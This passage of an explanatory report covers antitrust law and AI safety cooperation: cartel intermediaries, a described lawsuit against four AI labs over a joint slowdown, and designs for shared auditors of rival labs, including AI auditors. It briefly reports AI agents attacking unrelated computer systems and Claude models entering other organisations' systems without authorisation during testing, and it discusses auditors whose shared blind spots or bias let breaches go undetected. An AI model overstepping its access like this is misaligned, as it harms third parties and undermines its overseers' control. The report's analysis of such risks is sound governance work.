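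Secrecy has helped at least one real cartel, whose firms took turns winning contracts. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026) shows that such a cartel can earn more if the chosen winner picks its bid partly at random and hides it from the other members, who then cannot be sure of undercutting it. Using the cartel's bids, the paper estimates that this secrecy may have raised profits by about 56 percent.

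Aggregation and anonymity therefore give less protection against collusion than they seem to. Competitors can sometimes work out one firm's figures from a total, and even a total that hides every firm's figures may be all the information a cartel wants. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared, but this is weak evidence of innocence. More disclosure would not necessarily be safer, since Agri Stats gave processors far more detail and prices allegedly rose.

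### The same audit for a different purpose

The five questions from the start bring out how differently the two firms worked.

| Question | Agri Stats, as alleged | AC-Treuhand |
|---|---|---|
| What nonpublic data went in? | Audited ledgers covering sales, costs, wages and production | Producers' sales figures |
| What came back? | Price comparisons, rankings and figures for each plant | Sales data for the cartel's markets |
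| Whose objective did it serve? | Its stated aim was to raise the profits "of all participants" | The producers, who paid it to help run their cartel |
| How did it detect and punish departures? | Processors could watch each other's output, but Agri Stats punished only those that withheld data | It monitored the agreements and mediated disputes, and left any retaliation to the producers |
| Who outside paid? | Grocers, restaurants and people who ate meat | Manufacturers that bought stabilisers, and their customers |

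AC-Treuhand's checks did harm because the producers had already agreed to something unlawful. An accountant could check the same invoices in the same offices for a good purpose. Suppose the law required stabiliser producers to pay a recycling fund €10 for every tonne they sold. The fund would need an auditor to catch any producer that sold 340 tonnes but reported 300. If the auditor reported only to the fund, and the fund published nothing about individual firms, no producer would learn anything about a competitor's sales.

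A lawful purpose would not protect an auditor that also sent every producer a monthly list of the others' tonnages. In the Agri Stats case, the government did not have to allege that meat processors had agreed on quotas or prices, because it argued that the information they received was harmful by itself. The settlement therefore leaves the auditing in place and restricts what Agri Stats can report and to whom.

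Restricting what an intermediary reports works less well when the commitment it checks limits competition. An auditor could tell the three producers only whether each had kept to its quota, without disclosing prices, customers or tonnages, and the cartel would still know whom to punish.

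## Buist v. Anthropic: the AI labs' plan to slow down

Unlike the chemical producers who hired AC-Treuhand and kept their agreement secret, the heads of four competing AI companies in September 2026 publicly discussed slowing their work. They gave safety as the reason. Six days later, paying customers sued the companies under section 1, alleging that the four had agreed directly with one another to restrain competition. Such an agreement would not require a hub, because the companies' leaders could read each other's posts.

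### From a conditional pledge to a public plan

In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. According to the essay, Anthropic expected that if labs could check on one another, it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each to verify that the others had stopped, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

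Anthropic reasoned that a lab pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead. A lab that keeps working while its rivals pause is like the firm in the two-firm example that charges 3.75 while the other charges 5. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, called for a six-month pause in an open letter. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

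The term "pacing" caught on in 2026. It means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems above a given level of capability. According to AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading labs signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars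 of damage.

The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Most of the antitrust risk lies in the proposed limits on progress. Amodei wrote in the essay that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordination would give the labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also acknowledged the legal problem. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei thought the government need not join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

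Leaders of three other AI labs replied to Amodei's essay the day it appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay came out at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work "but the direction is correct".

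The response in Washington was less welcoming. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the companies wanted rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that would serve the companies. Either company could lawfully have slowed down alone, but doing so together would have strengthened the case that customers were about to bring.

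### What the subscribers allege

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* places the subscribers in Florida and California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, they want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They make a single claim under section 1 and ask for three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement.

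Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes the complaint's core allegation that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' posts were the acceptance. The confirmation came on September 15, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the three companies other than SpaceXAI had been cooperating for some weeks.

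The plaintiffs also allege private contacts, including regular meetings since July of a working group of company representatives, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). They also cite a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the filing relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes in it.

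In the cinema case, the government had to infer the film distributors' agreement from a letter sent to all of them, whereas the subscribers say they can quote the competitors directly. Amodei runs one of the four companies, so he was a competitor rather than an outsider arranging a deal among others. The evaluators in his first step might eventually serve as a hub, but the companies could be liable even if no evaluator ever entered a lab.

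Amodei's request for a waiver is central to the complaint. The plaintiffs argue that it shows the companies understood the antitrust risk, and that the companies went ahead with the plan even though neither Congress nor any agency had permitted or required it. On September 14, Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait "for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin.

The request proves little, because a company that asks whether a plan is lawful may be trying to obey the law. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs but ambiguous. He was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which OpenAI could do through better testing without any agreement on speed.

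**Slower improvement as a restriction on output.** Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more. The subscribers argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly does similar harm, because people who pay for an AI service are also paying for future improvements. If the improvements come more slowly at the same price, customers get less for their money. The complaint calls this loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

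Suppose competition would have produced a better model in March, worth an extra $5 a month to a subscriber, but an agreement delays it until June. The subscriber still pays $20 a month and loses $15 in value over the three months. The damages would be $45 after tripling. With millions of subscribers, even a short delay could cost the companies a great deal.

As of October 3, none of the four companies had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, was set for December 23. The allegations remain unproven. The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding on a slowdown among themselves, but not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation or even an exemption.

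### Where the case is weak

The executives endorsed slowing down, but none publicly named a rate of progress, a capability threshold or a release date. Berkowitz observed the next day that it remained to be seen whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant. An executive can also think the whole industry should slow down without promising to do anything about it.

The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that, under the cinema ruling, knowingly accepting an invitation to act jointly can be enough, and that Amodei's second step plainly called for joint action. But the film distributors went on to put identical terms into their licences. For a comparable case, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the labs changed their training or release plans because they expected their rivals to do the same.

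The evidence is also uneven. Lehane's statement and the July statement concern Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the plaintiffs have little against SpaceXAI besides Musk's three-word post. A working group on safety might discuss test methods, security and accidents without discussing speed. The companies' internal messages could settle the matter either way, if the case reaches discovery.

The labs' next moves will be hard to interpret. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed training. In the essay Lotz covered, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's steps towards pacing as voluntary and unilateral. Section 1 does not forbid a company to slow down alone. The subscribers could answer that Anthropic explained in mid-2026 why a lab gains little by pausing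 alone. A delay that makes sense only if rivals delay too is the kind of conduct against self-interest that the Third Circuit counted as evidence of agreement in the Atlantic City case. Anthropic could reply that it delayed because the model was unsafe, which would be a good reason whatever its rivals did.

Injury is even harder to prove. The plaintiffs date the agreement to September 2026 and concede that it has not yet affected any product on sale, because development takes months. They argue that it has already changed the companies' investments and planned release dates. That may be enough to seek an injunction against future harm, but damages require an estimate of what subscribers have lost.

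To calculate the loss, an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. In the rent studies, researchers could compare landlords who used the software with landlords who did not. Here the alleged conspirators include most of the leading American labs, so there are few similar companies to compare them with. Models may also keep improving quickly, and Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast" under pacing. In that case, the plaintiffs would have to show that models would have improved even faster without the agreement.

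### Public safety as a defence

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the labs will want to argue that it protected the public. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

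The Court refused to consider whether that was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." By passing the Act, Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results. Defendants can argue that their agreement helps competition or does it little harm, but not that competition itself is dangerous.

The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason matters less for the labs than it normally would. Felstead explains that a court might treat a joint pause as an output restriction and condemn it under the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, the labs could offer justifications, but *Professional Engineers* might exclude the one they care about most.

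Some safety cooperation avoids the problem. Buyers can't easily tell which AI model is safest, and a common test would help them compare, so labs that agreed on one could honestly say it improved competition. That argument covers an agreement on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and perhaps on publishing the results, but not an agreement on when to release the next model, because buyers learn nothing from a delay.

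### When strangers bear the risk

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that advanced AI is different, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who take no part in the sale. Competition rewards a company for giving its customers what they want, but not for protecting anyone else.

Suppose that releasing a model six months early is worth $3 billion to a lab and its customers together, but adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion, which is in the range of the damage Amodei feared. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the early release makes society $2 billion worse off. The lab and its customers would still choose it, and a careful lab that waited would lose business to a less careful one. The threat of lawsuits after an accident might not deter them, since a lab could not pay damages greater than its assets.

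But outsiders were at risk in the engineers' case too, since people who drive across a bridge do not choose the engineer who designed it. The Court recognised that engineers' work affects public safety and said that this did not change its analysis. An exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act, because so many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm if made badly. The labs would have to argue that the size of a possible AI disaster makes it different in kind from a collapsed bridge, and the 1978 decision gives them little support for that argument.

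The exception also has a practical problem. If the chance of an accident in the example were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the expected harm would be only $50 million, and a delay would waste nearly $3 billion. The labs might welcome a joint delay in either case, because it would spare them the cost of racing each other. Their agreement would therefore be poor evidence of real danger, and a court would have to estimate the danger itself. One antitrust expert, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), considers that kind of balancing beyond the remit and expertise of the competition agencies.

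The risk to outsiders is a strong argument for slowing AI development if the danger is anywhere near as large as Amodei believes, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the labs decide among themselves how much to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A limit on everyone's speed tends to favor the leading company, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

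### A waiver, guidance or a law

Felstead wants a narrow legal route for safety cooperation, with conditions that stop it from being used to hide ordinary collusion. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. It is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. It is greater if each lab contracts separately with a common auditor, and greatest if the labs make a formal pact.

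A pause, like a cartel, needs an agreed limit, monitoring and punishment to work. Felstead notes that these features also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is safer in court, but it would probably collapse as soon as one lab suspected another of cheating.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue for structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. The charge has some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks without an exemption, and Altman said that OpenAI did not need one to begin. But the request could also be sincere. The early work may have covered only legally safe subjects such as testing, while a limit on the speed of AI development would expose the companies to years of litigation and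 triple damages.

The Chamber put the question to a panel of antitrust experts with a wide range of political views. Most opposed a formal exemption and favoured guidance from the agencies. Several suggested that the labs describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently intend to sue. One thought a standard-setting organisation could handle the safety concerns under existing law, while another warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

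The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them. The agencies later opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines and took public comments until April 24, 2026. Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation among AI labs. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance on the subject in November.

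Guidance from the agencies would make cooperation less risky, but it would not have prevented *Buist*. A business review letter or waiver does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and Felstead adds that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general. A judge might find the agencies' view persuasive but would not have to follow it. The labs would need Congress to grant them immunity, the option that most of the Chamber's experts liked least.

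Congress could instead order the slowdown. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent the risks. Amodei has also moved toward legislation. His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the most advanced AI. Since September the White House has also backed embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence, but evaluators alone do not slow development.

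Legislators writing such a law would have to choose a capability threshold and keep it up to date, while knowing far less about the technology than the companies they regulated. Amodei also thinks democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In June Felstead thought no such law was close, and Trump's rejection of regulation in September made one less likely. If Congress did pass one, the subscriber in the earlier example would still wait three months for the better model and lose the same $15, but would have no antitrust claim.

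## A common auditor for rival AI labs

Anthropic said it would slow down if other leading labs verifiably did the same, so a joint slowdown needs an auditor who can inspect competing companies. The auditor would see far more than the labs' existing shared intermediary, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that funds safety research and helps members such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI exchange information. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to recognise attempts to copy their models.

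### Pausing when a rival fails a test

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. It relies on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
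2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They also stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

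Suppose Lab A's new model fails a cyberattack test while Labs B and C are training models of similar strength. All three labs pause. A loses less than it would by pausing alone, because B and C cannot overtake it during the pause, so it has less reason to fear failing a test. Customers of all three labs wait longer for better models. Lab D, whose models are too weak to count as similar, continues and narrows the gap.

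The antitrust risk depends on what the labs promise. In the voluntary version, they promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. Felstead sees little risk in that, because section 1 requires an agreement. But each lab would have to decide independently to pause. If three labs paused every time a fourth sent them a notice, a court might infer an understanding from the pattern, much as the Third Circuit did from the hotels' conduct.

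In the contractual version, the labs agree with each other to hire a tester, report failures and pause. Felstead thinks this carries considerable risk because the per se rule might apply.

In the third version, each lab replaces that contract with its own agreement with a mutual outside auditor, which tests all the frontier models the lab develops. The lab promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead calls this "more defensible" than a formal pact, but notes that one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output.

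Separate contracts may protect the labs less than they protected the Las Vegas hotels, whose licences left them free to set their own prices. A lab's contract with the mutual auditor would expressly limit what the lab could develop. The promise to stop when a rival fails would also be pointless unless rivals had agreed to the same tests. Unlike a hotel buying pricing software, a lab would be unlikely to sign unless its rivals did too, so a court could easily infer the rim, an agreement among the labs themselves.

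Felstead suggests that the labs might defend the scheme under the rule of reason. Courts sometimes apply this rule when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game. An independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would help the labs argue that their case is similar. The comparison is strained, because labs have sold models for years without any such scheme. More practically, objective tests prevent anyone from calling a pause just to protect sales.

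The auditor might also qualify as a standard-setting organisation. A 1993 statute, later amended, requires courts to judge such bodies' standards work under the rule of reason. But its protection for joint research excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead doubts that it covers pauses. The statute might protect the shared tests but not the labs when they act on the results.

A notice of failure also contains commercial information, because a model that can break into computer networks is a capable one, and the notice has to describe the problem well enough for other labs to recognise similar models of their own. If only four labs use the auditor, Lab B knows that the notice concerns one of three competitors. Lab B can't act on this during the pause, but it will still have the information afterwards.

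### Reporting how labs use their chips

An auditor could check compute, the processing power that labs use to build and run models. Compute is easier to measure than danger because it comes from physical chips and only a few companies have enough of it to work at the frontier. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future.

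*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute. For example, a lab might report how much goes to AI research and development, safety research, and external inference (running finished models for customers). Outside auditors, ideally with government support, would check that the compute they can see is used as reported and that the lab has left none out. Lifland would like the public to see the figures but does not consider this essential.

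The reports would let a lab prove that it was keeping to a limit, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Lifland's example of a limit is a 10 percent cap on the share of compute used for AI research and development. Lifland prefers such a cap to a rule that only delays large training runs. During a delay, researchers would keep finding better methods, and the unused improvements could produce a sudden jump once training resumed. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and has only medium confidence in the overall argument.

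Lifland thinks even rules that don't mention compute would need this kind of audit. If a lab promises to wait before using a new model internally, an auditor has to know what all the lab's chips are doing to confirm that none is running the model. Auditors could also verify narrower claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that certain compute is used only for inference, not training.

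Unlike a cartel's quota, a research cap could benefit customers at first. If a lab cut research from 40 percent of its compute to 10 percent, it could use the other 30 percent to serve customers, who might get lower prices or higher usage limits straight away. IFP, a think tank, defines pacing to include moving compute and staff from dangerous automated research to inference and new applications. Slower improvement would hurt customers later, and this is the loss that the subscribers allege in *Buist*.

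That short-term benefit would not make a joint cap lawful. European law lists limits on technical development among its examples of restrictive agreements. A lab would have a much easier defence if it set its own cap and hired an auditor to prove compliance, without arranging either step with its rivals.

### The White House accord

The first of these audits to begin will probably come from a document that limits neither research nor releases. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It runs to two pages. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have:

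- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism and described the terms for outside assessment as broad. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, however, quote the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

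On December 3, the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to aim for their board committees to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

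The reported terms neither require nor forbid two labs to hire the same auditor. Labs could easily end up sharing one if only a few firms have the skill to examine advanced models. The terms also don't list the records an auditor may see. To judge whether controls work during training, an auditor would probably have to see unreleased models and accident reports. The auditor's report goes to the client's board committee, and the terms don't mention rival labs, government agencies or the public as recipients.

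The government has a separate source of information. In October the task force told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The accord's main competition risk may come less from the audits than from the regular meetings the companies agreed to hold to set safety standards, which give competitors a recurring occasion to talk. The labs could adopt the rules that RealPage's settlement sets for its user meetings and add launch dates and research budgets to the list of forbidden subjects.

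Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He attended the December meeting. He had earlier voted against withdrawing the agencies' guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). A competition official's attendance may discourage the companies from straying into commercial subjects, but it gives them no immunity from private lawsuits.

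### The five questions

| Question | Mutual auditor | Compute disclosures | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nonpublic data goes in? | Test results for unreleased models | Total compute and its uses | Whatever the auditor needs to judge safety controls |
| What comes back? | Notice that a rival's model has failed | Confirmation of the lab's figures, and perhaps the figures themselves | A report to the lab's own board committee |
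| Whose objective does it serve? | The labs that hire it, and the public if the tests measure real danger | Labs that want to prove restraint, and those who want to hold them to it | The lab that hires it, through its board |
| How does it detect and punish departures? | It tests every frontier model, and a lab that ignored a pause would break its contract | It checks the figures, but others would have to impose any penalty | It reports weak controls, with no outside enforcement |
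| Who outside pays? | Customers of every lab that pauses | Customers, if a cap slows improvement or the figures soften competition | Probably no one, unless the auditor carries information between labs |

A common auditor would resemble RealPage most in its access to competitors' confidential information. With four clients, it would see four labs' unreleased models or compute records. It could reveal some of this information without sharing any files. For example, if it told Lab B that the lab's safety testing took twice as long as usual, Lab B would learn something about its competitors' testing. Agri Stats' account managers gave similar advice about prices.

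The auditor differs in what it does with its knowledge. In all three designs, its job doesn't include recommending a price or a launch date, and its fee doesn't depend on the labs' profits. Unlike a sales agent on commission, an auditor on a fixed fee gains nothing directly when customers pay more. But it still wants to keep its clients, and AC-Treuhand helped a cartel without taking a share of its profits.

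The mutual auditor is the least passive of the three, because its notice obliges competitors to stop work.

However little the auditor publishes, it will also resemble a cartel's hub by making a slowdown easier to sustain. A lab that breaks a shared research cap gains an advantage until its rivals find out, and an auditor would shorten that time. The effect is the same whether the labs want to prevent a disaster or only to save money by competing less, and the auditor cannot tell from its checks which motive they have.

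### What a rival could learn from a report

The numbers in this example are invented. Lab A has 1 million chips and has promised to use no more than 10 percent of its compute for AI research and development. Its auditor reports every quarter, and Lab B, which competes with A for business customers, reads the reports.

| Use of Lab A's compute | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | 9% | 4% |
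| Safety research | 6% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 65% | 83% |
| Unused | 20% | 2% |

Suppose the auditor publishes only a yes-or-no finding, and Lab B reads "under the cap" in both quarters. B can work out that Lab A used at most 100,000 chips for research and development, but it learns nothing about how A divided the rest.

Even this short answer tells B something about A's timing. If B's engineers estimate that a new model takes 300,000 chip-months of research and development (a chip-month is one chip running for a month), then A needs at least three months from the day it starts. B can relax a little, as the head of Sanderson Farms did after seeing Agri Stats' data. Here, though, most of the reassurance comes from the cap itself, and labs that fear being overtaken need some reassurance before they will slow down.

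If the auditor publishes the full table, B can infer much more. Between the two quarters, A's research and development fell by more than half while its safety work nearly doubled. A may have finished training a model and begun testing it for release, so B might expect a launch soon. B could respond by releasing its own model sooner, which would help customers but might shorten B's safety tests.

B also learns how many new customers A can take. In the first quarter, A has 200,000 spare chips, enough to serve about 31 percent more usage. In the second, it has 20,000, enough for about 2 percent more.

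This affects B's prices. Suppose B serves its customers with 400,000 chips and earns $2,000 a month per chip, or $800 million a month. It considers raising its prices by 10 percent.

- If A has plenty of spare capacity, B expects to lose 15 percent of its usage to A. It would then earn 340,000 × $2,200, or $748 million, so the increase would be a mistake.
- If A is nearly full, B can lose no more usage than A's 20,000 spare chips can handle. It would earn 380,000 × $2,200, or $836 million, so the increase would pay.

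If the auditor publishes only a yes-or-no finding, B doesn't know whether A is short of chips. If B thinks both possibilities are equally likely, it expects to earn $792 million after raising its prices, so it leaves them unchanged. With a prompt breakdown, B raises its prices whenever A runs short of chips. B's customers then pay 10 percent more, although no one has discussed prices and the auditor has published only accurate figures.

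The example leaves out other labs, and assumes that B's costs don't change and that no customer gives up the service. B might also notice A's shortage without a report, for example if A began limiting its customers' usage. With different numbers, B could cut its prices in response to learning that A had spare capacity. The risk is therefore smaller in practice than the calculation suggests, but publishing the customer share doesn't help prove that A kept to its cap.

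### Safeguards and their costs

A yes-or-no report protects customers best, but the public learns little from it. Readers could not tell a lab at 9.9 percent from one at 2 percent, see how much either spent on safety, or judge whether 10 percent was the right cap. The auditor could partly address this by publishing the finding at once and the breakdown later. If B saw A's April–June figures only in December, the expected launch would probably have happened by then, and A might have bought more chips.

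The right delay is hard to choose. The 45-day average in Agri Stats' settlement is a poor guide, because chicken production follows a more regular schedule than AI research. A delay of six months could be too long for public debate about a technology that changes this fast, so the yes-or-no finding should be published before the rest.

Sending the details to the government would keep them from rivals altogether. The auditor would work like the one in the recycling example. Labs would still need some public confirmation, because a lab that slows down only if others do has to know whether they have. An agency could publish the yes-or-no findings and keep the rest confidential. But the public would have to trust officials it could not check, and labs might be less candid with an agency that could use their records against them.

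Congress is considering a bill that uses the government in a similar way. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced on July 23, would protect some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust claims, according to Just Security. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address risks the bill covers. They would also need internal controls on the use of shared information for other purposes. Even if the bill fails, labs could write this last requirement into an auditor's contract.

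Separate audit teams would serve the same purpose inside the auditing firm. Each team could open only one lab's records. This would make accidental hints less likely, but the firm would repeat some work, and a team might miss a weakness that a colleague had just found at another lab. The firm's managers could still combine the records unless the contract and the computer systems prevented it.

Published methods would help outsiders judge whether an audit is meaningful. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims about AI models from 12 developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21 percent from what the developers had released. An auditor could publish how it counts chips, what it classes as research and how sure it has to be before it reports a breach. It should keep some test questions private, because a test is less informative once developers have seen it. Fixed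 methods would also make it harder for an auditor to favour one client and support the labs' argument that the results leave no room for discretion.

Hiring several auditors is the most direct way to stop one body from seeing everything. It should work better than splitting a pricing hub, because auditors don't set prices. Labs might choose the most lenient auditor, but a common standard would limit this, and labs need that more than a common auditor. Four auditors can each report that a lab is under a 10 percent cap if they all define research the same way.

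Coordinated pausing is harder to divide among separate auditors. If one lab's failed test must stop the others, its auditor has to tell the other auditors or a central office, which then becomes the hub. A central office that handled only failures would still know far less than an auditor that tested every model. Compute audits may also need some contact between auditors, because a lab can do research on models that another company runs, and measuring that research may require records from both companies.

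The labs could ask the Justice Department to review an audit scheme's design before they adopt it. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for companies dealing with a sudden threat. The delay matters less for an audit scheme because its terms should stay the same for years.

### An AI system as the auditor

An AI auditor could read far more records than a team of people and check them continuously. It could also reduce the danger of one body seeing every rival's secrets. A human auditor remembers Lab A's secrets when visiting Lab B, but an AI auditor could run on computers inside Lab A, send out only a yes-or-no finding and leave its working notes there to be deleted. The other labs would need proof that the agreed program had done the audit and that no other information had left Lab A.

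That benefit would disappear if the company supplying the auditor collected the records to improve its next version. A single model would then learn from every lab's secrets, much as RealPage's models learned from competing landlords' leases. The contract would have to forbid this, and someone would have to check that the supplier complied.

If rival labs all use the same AI auditor, its mistakes can also repeat at every lab. Suppose four labs commit the same kind of breach and each auditor has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the auditors err independently, all four breaches go undetected once in 10,000 cases. If the auditors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, this could happen as often as once in 10. Copies of a model can err together, as the nine Haiku agents did when they all chose the same facility.

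The problem is worse if one of the audited labs built the auditor. The hub would then also be a spoke, as if RealPage owned apartment buildings in every city where it advised landlords. The lab that built the auditor would have a reason to make it lenient toward its own models and strict toward its rivals' models. Under a compute cap, a false finding against a rival would hurt only the rival. Under coordinated pausing, it would also stop the lab's own work on similar models. This gives a leading lab some reason to be fair, but a lab too far behind to have similar models could keep working while the leaders stopped.

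The bias can be unintentional. If the same people trained the auditing model and the model it examines, on much of the same data, the auditor may overlook faults the two models share.

Felstead recounts that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. The tests were limited to public models, so neither company had to reveal an unfinished product. An auditor that examined models during training would need much deeper access, and rivals have reason to be cautious about giving it to each other's models. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

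A safer arrangement would use two AI auditors from developers outside the group, or an open model that every lab could inspect beforehand. Two auditors that each missed 10 percent of breaches would both miss 1 percent if their errors were independent, but the figure may be higher for models trained on similar text. When the two disagreed, a person would have to check the lab's records and decide which was right.

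## Oil producers and AI treaties: a common verifier for rival states

Governments can also share a verifier. One group of oil-producing states openly runs a cartel with the help of outside monitors. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) was founded in 1960 and has set production quotas since 1982. OPEC+ is a wider alliance that includes Russia and Kazakhstan. Its members compete for the same customers, and some are political enemies, but they agree to limit production to support the price of oil.

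### How outsiders measure the oil

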